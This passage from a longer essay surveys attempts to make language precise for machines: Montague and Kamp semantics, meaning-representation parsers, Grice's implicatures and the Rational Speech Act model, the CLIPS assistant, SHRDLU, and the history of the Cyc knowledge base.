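The structure is true if some choice of x and y meets all the conditions. When the next sentence is "He beats it", the reader adds beat(x, y) to the same structure, which connects the pronouns to the farmer and the donkey across the full stop. The word "every" creates a pair of structures instead:

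[x, y : farmer(x), donkey(y), own(x, y)] ⇒ [beat(x, y)]

The pair is true if every choice of x and y that meets the conditions on the left also meets the condition on the right. In both cases, "a donkey" contributes a new individual y and the condition donkey(y). The surrounding structure determines whether it means "some donkey" or "every donkey". Attempto's translator also produces structures of this type.

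Some followers of Montague objected that Kamp's theory relied on these structures as an extra layer between words and meanings. In the early 1990s Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof got similar results by changing the logic itself, so that a quantifier in one formula could affect later formulas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that sentence boundaries are not a fundamental obstacle to Montague's approach.

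Under the same analysis, "Every driver who has a coin puts it in the parking meter" means that a driver with five coins puts in all five. Most people would take one coin to be enough. The donkey sentence has the same grammar, so the listener has to use knowledge of parking meters to interpret this one differently.

### The words and the fragment

The derivation of "every man loves a woman" left the symbols man and love unchanged, without defining what a man is or what loving consists of. *On PTQ*, a survey of Montague's 1973 paper, describes this as a design feature of his method. The models fix how the meanings of sentences relate to one another but leave open which things the words apply to. Some of the animals that count as wolves in one model can count as sheep in another, equally acceptable one. Replacing key labels with names like G1073, as in McDermott's test, would therefore make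 no difference to a Montague grammar.

Montague added some conditions on particular words, which he called meaning postulates. One equates seeking something with trying to find it, and another requires a name to stand for the same individual in every possible world. These conditions still allow very odd models, such as one with only a single individual, where "Some man is not Bill" can be false at all times and in all possible worlds. Researchers could exclude such models one by one or fix a single intended model that matches the real meanings of English words, but *On PTQ* notes that the second option would in effect abandon the approach.

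Defenders of the programme reply that it was never meant to explain individual words. Montague's stated aim was to characterise truth and entailment, and he wanted to show how the meanings of words combine, whatever those meanings are. Reinhard Muskens notes in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2011) that such theories are compatible with many competing accounts of word meaning, as long as those accounts use the same logical language. The textbook draft *Invitation to formal semantics* (2025) still treats entailments as the main data for a theory of meaning. A theory that predicts them correctly has achieved something, even if it does not distinguish the meanings of "wolf" and "sheep".

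This reply is a convincing defence of a branch of linguistics, but someone giving orders to a machine needs more. A program can infer from "Delete no files" and the fact that backups are files that it must delete no backups. Whether emptying a file without removing it counts as deleting depends on the meaning of "delete", which the grammar does not specify.

Definitions would not remove every difficulty. Montague modelled what a sentence expresses by the possible worlds and times at which it is true, so sentences true in exactly the same circumstances express the same thing. "Woodchuck" and "groundhog" name the same species. On the simplest version of the theory, John cannot believe that Phil is a groundhog without believing that Phil is a woodchuck, although a person who knows only one of the words easily could. Researchers have proposed several finer-grained accounts of meaning to deal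 with this.

The theory's coverage is also limited. The version in *PTQ Revisited* has 34 words and set phrases, excluding placeholders, and 17 kinds of grammar rule. Montague made his fragment "as simple and restricted as it can be" while including the puzzles about quantifiers and reference that interested him. He expected the method to extend to very large parts of English. Linguists have since analysed plurals, questions, tense and much else, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy they now rarely write complete fragments. They usually study one phenomenon and give exact rules only for meaning, so their results do not form a single grammar that a machine could run.

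Most of this work concerns statements, but people direct machines mainly with requests and questions. Montague suggested how to include both, and later researchers treated a question as the set of its possible answers. To explain how people use sentences in conversation, researchers have had to consider more than grammar, including the perspectives of the people talking. The rules described here also do not cover most of what speakers imply.

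### Programs that parse any sentence

Computational linguists have built programs that accept almost any English sentence. One of them, Boxer, which Johan Bos developed in the 2000s, produces Kamp's discourse representation structures. A separate parser, trained on sentences whose structure people had marked by hand, first finds the most probable grammatical structure, including what each prepositional phrase modifies. Boxer then applies exact rules to that structure to combine lambda terms for the words, much as Montague did.

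The Parallel Meaning Bank, a project at the University of Groningen, pairs sentences in English, German, Dutch and Italian with structures of the same type, some of them corrected by hand. It labels words with senses from WordNet, an electronic dictionary, so the two meanings of "bat" get different labels. A human reader can look up the definition behind each label, but in the logic the label is still an unanalysed symbol.

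Abstract Meaning Representation, introduced in 2013, omits some logical detail to make annotation easier. It represents a sentence as a graph that records who does what to whom. "Every man loves a woman" has one graph, with "every" attached to "man" as a modifier. The graph does not distinguish between the two formulas derived above, so a parser can produce the correct graph without determining whether there is one woman or several.

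Researchers usually score these parsers by breaking each graph into small statements and comparing them with those in a graph made by people. The score combines the share of the parser's statements that are correct with the share of the human graph's statements that the parser found. A perfect match scores 1. By 2023 the best parsers for Abstract Meaning Representation scored about 0.85 on a standard English test set.

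A parser can score highly and still make a serious mistake. The graph for "The boy does not want to go" contains seven basic statements. Three introduce the wanting, the boy and the going, another three connect them, and one marks the negation. A parser that missed only the negation would score above 0.9 with a graph that means the boy wants to go. In an instruction such as "Do not delete the files", missing the negation would matter more than getting everything else right.

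Mensfelt and colleagues report that large language models now do much of the translation from ordinary language into formal representations. Such a model may well pick the natural reading of the sentences about Swedish kings and mothers, because its training text contains plenty about both. But it chooses by learned patterns, which do not guarantee that it will find the meaning the speaker intended. Complete formalisation was supposed to provide that guarantee through fixed rules leading from each sentence to its one intended meaning.

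## Modelling what speakers imply: the Rational Speech Act model

Under Montague's rules, "Some athletes smoke" is true even if all athletes smoke. But most listeners will conclude that some athletes do not smoke. A machine that follows human intent has to draw this conclusion when, and only when, the speaker meant it.

In lectures at Harvard in 1967, the philosopher Paul Grice explained how listeners manage this. The published text, *Logic and Conversation* (1975), opens with a dispute about formal languages. Formalists see the differences between ordinary words and logical symbols as defects of ordinary language, and want to construct an ideal language in which every sentence is clear and definitely true or false. Informalists reply that language has purposes besides science, and that people can know perfectly well what a word means without being able to define it. Grice thought both sides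 were largely wrong to assume that the meanings differ. In his account, "some" can mean the same in English as in logic, and the implication "not all" comes from the way people talk to one another.

### How a listener works out an implicature

Grice observed that people in a conversation usually cooperate to some degree. His cooperative principle tells speakers to contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. More specific rules, which he called maxims, come under four headings:

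- Quantity: give as much information as the conversation requires, and no more.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

In one of Grice's examples, A and B are planning a holiday in France, and A wants to visit a friend, C. A asks where C lives, and B answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." B knows that A needs a more exact answer, and nothing suggests that B is refusing to help. But naming a town without evidence would break a maxim of Quality. A therefore concludes that B does not know which town C lives in, although B never said so.

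The inference from "some" to "not all" relies on Grice's maxim of Quantity, because "all" would have been more informative without being longer. It works only if the speaker is well informed.

To reason like this, a listener needs the literal meaning of the words, the maxims, the context and background knowledge. Speaker and listener must both have this information and assume that the other has it. Grice described the maxims as if people talked only to exchange information, but he wanted to extend them to talk that directs other people's actions. He saw the same expectations in practical work. For example, someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

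### Why a dictionary cannot list implicatures

A program can't easily store implicatures as part of word meanings, because speakers can cancel them and the same word can suggest different things in different sentences. Grice noted that "X is meeting a woman this evening" normally suggests that she is not X's wife, mother or sister. "I broke a finger yesterday" suggests that the finger was the speaker's own, while "I have been sitting in a car all morning" suggests nothing about whose car it was. A dictionary would need three senses of "a" to cover these cases. Grice preferred one sense and an explanation of when listeners expect a speaker to be more specific.

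Some implicatures are also indefinite. Suppose A asks B how C is getting on in his new job at a bank, and B replies that C likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. B may be suggesting that C is easily tempted, or that his colleagues are treacherous. Grice held that when several explanations would make a remark cooperative, what the remark implies is left open between them.

Grice's principles are not definite enough for a program to use. He gave no way to measure how informative a remark is, and he admitted that the maxim of relevance concealed problems he had not solved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later theorists modified his principles or replaced them.

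### The model and a worked example

Michael Frank and Noah Goodman turned Grice's idea into a calculation in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012). Their approach became the Rational Speech Act model. In it, a listener imagines a speaker who is choosing words for a simpler listener, one who takes everything literally. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, give the three parts as follows, here with slightly simplified notation:

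Literal listener: L₀(s | u) ∝ P(s) × ⟦u⟧(s)

Speaker: S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α × (log L₀(s | u) − C(u)))

Pragmatic listener: L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S₁(u | s)

Here s is a state of the world and u is an utterance. L₀(s | u) is the probability that the literal listener gives to s after hearing u, and ∝ means that we scale the results to add up to 1. P(s) is the prior, the probability that the listener gave to s before anyone spoke. ⟦u⟧(s) is the literal meaning, which is 1 if u is true in s and 0 if not. C(u) is the cost of the utterance, such as its length. α is the speaker's rationality, and the higher it is, the more reliably the speaker picks the best utterance.

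The speaker's equation covers three of Grice's four headings. A false utterance gets a probability of zero (Quality), an utterance that is true in fewer states scores higher (Quantity), and one that takes more effort to produce scores lower (Manner). To cover the fourth, relevance, researchers have to add a variable for the question the speaker is trying to answer.

Suppose there are two states, "some but not all" and "all", and the speaker can say only "some" or "all". The states are equally likely beforehand, the cost term is zero for both words, and α is 1. The exponential and the logarithm then cancel, so the speaker chooses each word in proportion to the probability that the literal listener, on hearing it, would assign to the true state.

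1. The literal listener who hears "some" gives each state 0.50, because "some" is true in both. After "all", the literal listener is certain of "all".
2. A speaker who knows that the truth is "some but not all" has to say "some". A speaker who knows that it is "all" compares 0.50 for "some" with 1 for "all", and says "some" with probability 0.50 ÷ 1.50 = 1/3.
3. The pragmatic listener who hears "some" multiplies each prior by the speaker's probability of saying it. "Some but not all" gets 0.50 × 1 = 0.50, and "all" gets 0.50 × 1/3 = 0.17. After scaling, "some but not all" has a probability of 0.75.

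Now suppose that everyone, including the literal listener, starts out 90% sure of "all". Nothing else changes.

| After hearing "some" | Equal priors | Prior of 0.9 on "all" |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener's belief in "some but not all" | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Chance that a speaker who knows "all" is true says "some" | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Pragmatic listener's belief in "some but not all" | 0.75 | 0.19 |

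The speaker now has less reason to say "all", since a literal listener who hears "some" already expects "all" to be true. Hearing "some" still raises the pragmatic listener's belief in "some but not all" from 0.10 to 0.19, but "all" remains much more likely. Both columns use the same equations and the same literal meaning of "some", so the difference in prior beliefs is enough to reverse the conclusion.

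### Comparing the model with people

Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 people online. Each participant saw three objects, for example a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a particular object. Another group was told that a speaker had referred to one of the objects, but not which word the speaker used, and bet on which object the speaker meant. Their bets measured the priors. The last group was told the word, such as "blue", and bet on the object.

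"Blue" applies equally well to the square and the circle, but a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle". With equal priors and α at 1, the model therefore gives the blue square a probability of 0.60 and the blue circle 0.40. Across all the arrangements of objects, the predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the speakers' bets and 0.99 with the listeners'. Without the easy predictions of 0 and 100%, as when only one object fits the word, the listeners' correlation was still 0.87. The priors alone did not predict the listeners' bets.

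The model did worse when people had strong expectations. In one experiment, people read that John threw 15 marbles into a pool and that Kevin, who was watching, said, "Some of the marbles sank." Marbles almost always sink, so this resembles the example with a prior of 0.9. Participants still tended to conclude that some marbles had not sunk. Degen, Tessler and Goodman (2015) reported in *Wonky worlds* that a leading version of the model greatly overestimated the effect of world knowledge on how people interpret such sentences. The 0.19 in the table therefore follows from the equations but probably doesn't match what people would think.

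Degen and her colleagues improved the predictions by letting the listener doubt that the speaker had ordinary marbles and pools in mind. In the two-state example, suppose the listener thinks the prior for "all" is equally likely to be the usual 0.9 or, if something odd is going on, 0.5. On hearing "some", the listener's belief in "some but not all" is then 0.50 instead of 0.19. *Irrational Speaker or Wonky World*, by He and Kaiser, explores another possibility, that the listener may conclude that the speaker is less rational than expected.

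A listener also has to consider what the speaker could have known. Someone who sees only crumbs on John's plate may say "John ate some of the pizza" without knowing whether any is left in the box. Scontras and colleagues describe a version of the model in which the listener infers "not all" less strongly when the speaker has seen less. Experiments by Goodman and Andreas Stuhlmüller support this prediction.

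Other versions of the model handle problems that grammar leaves open. For a vague word like "heavy", the listener infers the likely weight and the likely cut-off together, so a heavy elephant can weigh more than a heavy backpack. For an ambiguous sentence like "Every horse didn't jump over the fence", the listener can weigh the reading on which no horse jumped against the reading on which only some did. But these models start from a list of possible readings supplied in advance. Unlike Montague's grammar, most of them do not build literal meanings from the parts of a sentence.

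### Who supplies the alternatives, priors and goals

In the worked example, the modeller let the speaker say only "some" or "all". If the speaker can also say "some but not all" at no extra cost, a speaker who knows that some but not all is true will say plain "some" only a third of the time. A speaker who knows that all is true also says "some" a third of the time, so when the pragmatic listener hears "some", their belief in "some but not all" falls from 0.75 back to 0.50 and the implicature disappears. Giving the longer phrase a cost restores part of the implicature. The result therefore depends on what the modeller thinks the speaker might have said, and Scontras and colleagues write that researchers have no settled method for deciding this. In many experiments the design fixes the options, for example by letting participants bet on only two words, but a person talking to a machine at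 home has no fixed list.

Frank and Goodman measured the priors in a separate experiment because they could not calculate which objects people would find noticeable. Other researchers have asked people how likely various prices or events are. These methods work for a handful of states, but a general-purpose assistant would need priors for almost anything a person could mention.

Researchers usually estimate α from the same kind of judgements that the model is supposed to explain. The model's results can depend heavily on α and on whether the literal listener uses a prior. In Frank and Goodman's original version, the literal listener has no prior and treats every state that fits the words as equally likely. If the prior probability of "all" is 0.9, removing the prior from the literal listener raises the final belief in "some but not all" from 0.19 to 0.25 when α is 1, but from 0.22 to 0.65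 when α is 4. A modeller could defend either version, even though they favour different states when α is 4.

The model also needs an assumption about the speaker's goals. Someone who complains of paying "a million dollars" for a coffee wants to express annoyance, not report the price. Someone who calls a friend's haircut "interesting" may be trying to spare the friend's feelings. Researchers can model both cases by letting the listener infer the goal, but they have to specify the possible goals beforehand.

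Defenders can fairly answer that every scientific model needs inputs, and that this model's inputs are explicit. When a prediction fails, as with the marbles, researchers can see which assumption to change. That is a good reason to use the model for studying conversation, but a machine acting on a request also needs inputs that are right for the person making the request.

### Reading between the lines of an instruction

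Long Ouyang worked on applying this kind of reasoning to program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program from examples of what the user wants. *How to Design AIs That Understand What Humans Want* (Davey, 2017) describes one of his tests. A person sees the strings A, AAA and AAAAA and has to guess the rule. "Any number of As" fits, but most people will choose "an odd number of As", because they assume that whoever chose the examples left out AA and AAAA on purpose.

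Suppose the strings can have at most six As. The odd rule then allows three strings and the general rule allows six. If the person giving the examples picks each one at random from those the rule allows, the odd rule makes these three examples eight times as likely, since each has a probability of 1/3 instead of 1/6. A literal program checks only whether the examples fit the rule, which gives it no basis for preferring the odd one. Ouyang hoped to build a tool that would take into account why the user had chosen those examples. Davey's article describes this aim but reports no results from a finished tool.

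Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built a system called CLIPS that does something similar for spoken requests. It watches what a person does as well as listening to what they say. Leaving out the details of timing, it calculates:

P(goal, plan | words, actions) ∝ P(goal, plan) × P(words | plan) × P(actions | plan)

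This has the same form as the pragmatic listener's equation. For each possible goal, CLIPS computes a plan that the person and the assistant carry out together. It then estimates how likely someone with that plan would be to act as the person did and say what the person said. To score the words, it assumes the person mentions a few important steps of the plan, and a language model estimates the probability of the actual sentence given those steps. CLIPS then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, weighting each goal by its probability.

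The assistant does not treat its own past actions as evidence of what the person wants. If it did, a robot that had not yet moved might infer from its stillness that the person wanted something that required no help.

One set of tests used a puzzle in which the person wants one of four gems, often behind locked doors that open with keys of the same colour. When the person asked for a red key and there were three, CLIPS inferred which one they needed from their movements. When they asked for one red key but would need two, it fetched both. When it could not tell which of two red doors the person meant, it opened the one that led to both of the gems they might want. In a simulated household, a person put three plates on a table and asked for "the forks and knives", and the assistant had to infer that they wanted three of each.

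The table gives the average probability that each method assigned to the person's true goal. For the puzzle, it also gives precision (the share of the chosen help that was right) and recall (the share of the right help that was chosen).

| Method | True goal, puzzle | Precision, puzzle | Recall, puzzle | True goal, household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Human participants | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | – |
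| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Literal reading, most efficient option | – | 0.65 | 0.54 | – |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 | – |

CLIPS could not give the true goal a probability of 1, because some problems left several goals possible. Its judgements correlated closely with those of 100 human participants, at 0.93 for goals and 0.96 for the choice of help. In the puzzle, the methods based on words alone, actions alone or literal readings took 1.26 to 1.68 times as long to reach the goal. OpenAI's GPT-4V, which could process images and text, did worst, but it received no worked examples, and its result is a poor guide to how current language models handle incomplete requests.

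The more informative comparison is between CLIPS and its partial versions. Using words and actions together worked much better than using either alone, which supports Grice's view that listeners need more than the sentence. But the researchers wrote the 55 problems themselves and designed many of them to contain this kind of ambiguity. To measure how much each method helped, they used a simulated person who followed the kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes. Real people may plan less well or change their minds.

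The researchers also listed the possible goals by hand, with four gems in the puzzle and 6 to 12 tasks in the household. CLIPS started by treating all the goals as equally likely, and it checked every one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that checking every goal would not work if there were too many. If a person wanted something not on the list, CLIPS would still divide all the probability among the listed goals. It also could not ask what the person meant, though the researchers suggested adding this in the future.

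### A formal interpreter for an informal language

The Rational Speech Act model weakens the objection that implicature depends too much on context to be formalised with exact rules. Once someone has specified the alternative utterances, the listener's prior beliefs, the effort each utterance takes and the speaker's goals, a program can calculate what the listener should believe. But the rules describe how a listener interprets English without changing English itself, and the calculation assigns probabilities to possible readings instead of guaranteeing one.

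A supporter of complete formalisation could try to accommodate the model by treating its priors and alternatives as part of the context. The full meaning of "some" might then be a fixed rule, like Kaplan's rule for "I", that gives a conclusion once we know what the listener believes and what else the speaker could have said. This is mathematically possible, but the context would have to contain the background knowledge that the proposal was meant to avoid relying on, which no message header records.

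A new language would not prevent implicatures either. In Frank and Goodman's game, "blue" has a single exact meaning, yet people still inferred more from it. The inference comes from asking why the speaker chose this word over another, which people could do just as well in Lojban. Users of a new language could agree to interpret it only literally, much as programmers expect a computer to run code as written, but they would then have to state everything they wanted. The person in the puzzle would first have to notice that they needed two red keys, and then ask for both.

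An interpreter that fills such gaps can also fill them wrongly. CLIPS treats an instruction as a partial list of steps in a larger plan, so it took a request for one key as a sign that the person would welcome another. Someone who wanted only one key could tell a human helper so, which would cancel the inference. CLIPS has no command for this because the commands in its model can only name actions to take, not actions to avoid. For a request like "delete this file", a helper that also deleted related files would be worse than one that followed the request literally.

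For requests in a limited setting, though, the model suggests a workable way to combine formal and ordinary language. CLIPS represents keys, doors, actions and goals in a formal planning language, which specifies what the person might want and what the machine can do about it. The person speaks ordinary English, and CLIPS uses probabilities to connect an incomplete request to one of the possible goals. People don't have to speak precisely, as they would under Carr's plan, but somebody still has to describe the possible goals precisely beforehand.

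## Cyc: writing down what everyone knows

CLIPS could interpret incomplete requests because its designers had listed everything a person might want. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote around 1970 as a doctoral student at MIT, also relied on a small world. It followed typed English commands about a simulated table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box, using a simulated robot arm to move the objects. When told to pick up a big red block, SHRDLU first cleared away the green block on top of it, which the command had not mentioned. When told to find a block taller than the one it was holding and "put it into the box", SHRDLU took "it" to mean the taller block. When Winograd typed "Grasp the pyramid" and there were several, the program replied that it did not understand which one he meant.

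SHRDLU could do this because Winograd could describe its whole world. Each object had a shape, a size, a colour and a place, and there was little else to know about it. Winograd knew that most conversation depends on much broader knowledge. In one of his examples, city councillors refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". The word "they" refers to the councillors, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", it refers to the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so a reader has to know something about councils and demonstrations to tell who "they" are.

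### Knowledge before language

Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, started the Cyc project in 1984 to write this kind of knowledge down for machines. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives a similar example: "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence." He adds that a pen is an enclosure in "The box is in the pen" but a writing tool in "The pen is in the box". Japanese has different words for cold and hot water, so a translator has to know that people fill a kettle with cold water and a teacup with hot water.

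Many researchers hoped that programs would pick up such facts by reading. Lenat thought this was circular, because a program that lacked the facts could not understand what it read. He also did not expect statistics about which words occur together to settle such questions. He concluded that people would have to enter about a million facts by hand, and that from the mid-1990s the program could then learn more by itself. According to Lenat, he and his colleague Mary Shepherd knew when they began that they had little chance of success, but they saw no alternative.

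The team first planned to encode encyclopedia articles, then realised that it needed what the articles leave out. For example, people have to be awake to eat, and nobody remembers events that have not happened yet. Half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Telling another adult these things might confuse or insult them.

Lenat and Marcus explain that the team found facts by reading random pieces of text and looking for places where the writer had relied on the reader's knowledge. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", readers know that "its" refers to the horse, but they would take it to mean the barn if "head" were replaced with "roof". A staff member would note that horses have heads and barns have roofs, then look for the most general version that was still usually true, such as "animals have heads". Staff then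 added related facts, such as that an animal has only one head and keeps it for life.

General rules greatly reduced the number of statements the team had to enter. It would take around a hundred million statements to tell Cyc that no moose is a mouse, and so on for 10,000 kinds of living thing. The team instead entered the biological classification and one rule, by which Cyc assumes that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other.

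### From frames to logic

At first, Cyc stored its knowledge in frames. A frame is a record about one concept, with slots for its properties. A frame for Austin might have "Texas" in the slot for its state. Frames work for facts that connect two things, but "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio" connects three. Frames were also awkward for sentences with quantifiers, such as "Every married person married someone", and for beliefs about other people's wishes, as in Lenat's example "Israel believes the U.S. wanted Arafat to receive the Nobel Peace Prize". Cyc's builders also wanted to make statements about other statements, for instance that an expert had entered most of the rules about meningitis in 1975.

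By the late 1980s, Cyc's developers had replaced frames with CycL, a language based on predicate logic. They added higher-order features, which allow statements about relations and about other statements as well as about individual things.

Lenat and Marcus show how Cyc reasons in this language with the case of a parent who sees their daughter take her first step. Is the parent smiling? A person answers at once, but Cyc needs six rules to get there:

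1. A person's daughter is one of their children.
2. People love their children.
3. Someone who sees an event knows who is doing what.
4. A first step is a significant accomplishment.
5. It makes people happy to find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
6. When something makes people happy, they smile.

To prove that the parent is smiling, Cyc assumes the opposite and combines statements two at a time. From the first two rules it derives that people love their daughters. It combines this with the description of the scene to derive that this parent loves this daughter. After about half a dozen more steps it reaches a contradiction. Because it treats the rules and the description as true, it rejects the assumption and concludes that the parent is smiling. The steps also serve as an explanation if somebody asks for one.

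### Noses, hearts and exceptions

All six rules have exceptions, as almost everything in Cyc does. One of Lenat's examples is that you can usually see people's noses, but not their hearts. In simplified notation, we might try to write this as:

∀x ∀y (faces(x, y) → (sees(x, nose(y)) ∧ ¬sees(x, heart(y))))

We could write a rule that, for any two people, if x faces y, then x sees y's nose and does not see y's heart, but this is false during heart surgery. If we add that a surgeon faces a patient and sees the patient's heart, the statements contradict each other, and in standard predicate logic anything follows from a contradiction. We could add a condition that y is not having surgery, but we would also need conditions for darkness, scarves and closed eyes. Nobody can list in advance every circumstance in which an ordinary rule fails. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence,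 called this the qualification problem. In one of his examples, a boat will carry people across a river unless it leaks, somebody has taken the oars, or something else has gone wrong.

Default reasoning deals with this by treating a rule as true unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Someone who learns only that two people are facing each other concludes that neither can see the other's heart. They withdraw that conclusion if they then learn that one is a surgeon operating on the other. Standard predicate logic doesn't allow this, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. In 1980 McCarthy and Raymond Reiter each published a formal system that does.

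Cyc's builders first gave each assertion a numerical certainty factor, such as 0.99982, to show how reliable it was. But they did not know the real probabilities, only that these were high. The numbers also made every rule comparable with every other. If one person gave a rule 0.97 and another gave an unrelated rule 0.96, Cyc would apply the first whenever the two conflicted, although nobody had decided that it should. Lenat writes that this became unmanageable with dozens of people making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules.

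So the team made most assertions true by default and kept numbers only where statistics existed. Where it mattered, people could state that one assertion was less likely than another. Cyc then collected arguments for and against each answer and compared them. In an example from Lenat and Marcus, Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, most Spaniards mainly speak Spanish at home, and most residents of Vitoria mainly speak Basque. These facts support different answers about which language Fred speaks at home, and Cyc gives priority to the argument for Basque because it is based on the more specific group.

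This lets Cyc answer without giving a number, but it also hides how much doubt has built up. Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If those steps used a hundred independent rules, each correct 99% of the time, all of the rules would be correct only about 37% of the time. The conclusion might still be true for other reasons, but the argument would be much weaker than any of its steps.

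The third change was adding contexts. Cyc originally kept all its assertions in one pool, so each had to be true everywhere. "You cannot see anything" is true in total darkness but contradicts the rule about noses, which assumes enough light. The team therefore divided the pool into contexts, also called microtheories, each with its own assumptions. For example, "there are Jedi" can be true in the Star Wars context and false in the real-world one. When Cyc carries an assertion from one context into another, it must also bring any assumptions that the two do not share. Contexts also meant the team did not have to find a single correct theory of time or causation, since different contexts could use different theories.

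Some contexts last only for a moment in a conversation. Within such a context, words like "now" and "he" refer to something definite. As with Kaplan's treatment of "I", somebody or something still has to supply the context.

### What stays the same

Describing change over time is a further difficulty, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in 1969. (The name is unrelated to the frames that Cyc used.) A formal description of an action has to state both what the action changes and what it leaves unchanged. For example, moving a block changes its position but not its colour. With a hundred kinds of action and a thousand properties, we might need close to 100,000 statements that a particular action leaves a particular property unchanged.

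SHRDLU avoided the problem because nothing on its table changed unless the arm changed it. The program could update the position of the block it had moved and leave the rest of its records as they were. For the wider world, a program can do something similar with a default rule that things stay as they were unless something changes them. But then every exception has to be specified, which is why the airplane example in Mensfelt and colleagues needed a line to record that the airplane had left the old airport.

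Many facts also change without anyone mentioning it. In Lenat and Marcus's example, someone who owns a house today probably owned it two years ago and will probably own it in three years. This becomes less likely the further the date is from today, and a divorce may change it at once. Somebody has to tell the machine how quickly such facts go out of date and which events interrupt them. Philosophers later used "the frame problem" more broadly, to mean the question of how a reasoner can tell which of its beliefs an event affects without checking all of them.

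### The price of saying everything

CycL can express much more than the controlled languages in Kuhn's survey, and expresses it precisely, but this expressiveness makes reasoning slower. Lenat and Marcus concede that a general program for drawing conclusions runs much too slowly in a logic that can represent everything people say in English.

Part of the reason is mathematical. An inference method is complete if it can find every conclusion that follows from a set of statements. Predicate logic has complete methods, though they may run forever when a conclusion does not follow. Full higher-order logic has none, which follows from Kurt Gödel's work on incompleteness. Most designers of reasoning systems respond by choosing a weaker language, but Cyc's builders, as Lenat puts it, gave up completeness in return for expressiveness and efficiency.

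The size of the collection makes matters worse. Lenat and Marcus estimate that a single step of reasoning from everything in Cyc could produce tens of billions of new conclusions, nearly all of them irrelevant to any given question.

People write each assertion in CycL. To reason faster, Cyc may also keep copies in other forms that suit particular kinds of reasoning. Each form has its own small program, called a reasoner. One reasoner handles relations that pass along a chain. To answer whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general theorem prover would have to go from city to state to country and so on up to the galaxy. The special reasoner has worked out all such chains beforehand and looks up the answer in one step. Another reasoner applies the quadratic formula, and another balances chemical equations.

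Cyc had 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. When Cyc was too slow at a new job, the staff showed its chain of reasoning to human experts and asked how they avoided so many steps. The staff often turned the answer into a new reasoner. The general theorem prover remained as a last resort until around 2013, when Lenat's team switched it off after noticing that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and run out of time. Lenat reported that the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

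This is good engineering, but it weakens the promise of complete formalisation. Rules may determine exactly what follows from a sentence even if no machine can work it out in time. Suppose a company tells a purchasing program to buy nothing from a certain supplier or any firm that supplier controls. The ban covers a distant subsidiary, but if the program runs out of time before it has traced the ownership, it will find no reason not to buy. Its designers have to decide whether it should then buy or ask.

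### Forty years of entries

By 1995 Cyc had about a million hand-written axioms and 100,000 basic concepts, which had taken a person-century of work. Lenat wrote that the project was approaching the point where Cyc could start to learn from text, and that he had very high hopes for the next ten years. In 2001 he expected volunteers on the internet to help take Cyc to 100 million assertions by 2007.

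Yuxi Liu's 2025 archival essay *Cyc* estimates that after 40 years the project had about 30 million rules and had taken about 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years of work. Lenat and Marcus also give 2,000 person-years, and report tens of millions of assertions. They say that software had made the work faster, but staff still checked every axiom by hand before adding it.

The two sets of figures allow a rough check on whether Cyc had begun to add knowledge on its own. A million axioms in 100 person-years is 10,000 per person-year, and 30 million in 2,000 person-years is 15,000. If Cyc had learned to read, the second rate should be many times the first. However, Liu estimates that the cost of an assertion fell about sevenfold after 2015. Existing knowledge might finally have made new entries easier, but the later entries may also have been simpler, since a client's business rules are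 usually already written down.

### Customers and outside tests

Lenat's company, Cycorp, sold Cyc to businesses and government agencies. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* lists the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among those who turned to Cyc for help preventing terrorism, detecting insider trading and streamlining databases.

More is known about the hospital. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system that helped the clinic find patients for medical studies. A doctor could type "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", a type of heart operation, and the system was meant to list suitable patients and explain why it chose each one. Lenat later said that the project had needed about 120,000 new assertions, and that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer queries were already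 in its knowledge base. If so, the hospital benefited from general knowledge that had not been written for any particular client. But the 95% figure comes from Cycorp itself, and nobody has published a comparison with a system built only for the hospital.

The clinic's system also had help from its users in translating English. It suggested pieces of formal query that might match what the doctor had typed, and the doctor picked the right ones. Cycorp's database on terrorism, which ran from 2004 to 2008, worked the same way. Cyc did much worse without such help. Panton and colleagues reported in 2006 that human reviewers judged about half of its automatic translations from English into CycL correct.

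Outsiders had few chances to test the system. For IEEE Spectrum's *Playing With Cyc*, a journalist downloaded OpenCyc, Cycorp's reduced public version, and found that it contained a lot about some subjects, such as terrorist tactics, but little about others. In 2010, Jordi Conesa, Veda Storey and Vijayan Sugumaran studied the version for researchers and found that a trained specialist could easily need several minutes just to choose the right context for a piece of knowledge. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who both favour giving machines explicit knowledge, wrote in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do. Some organisations had tested it but kept the results private.

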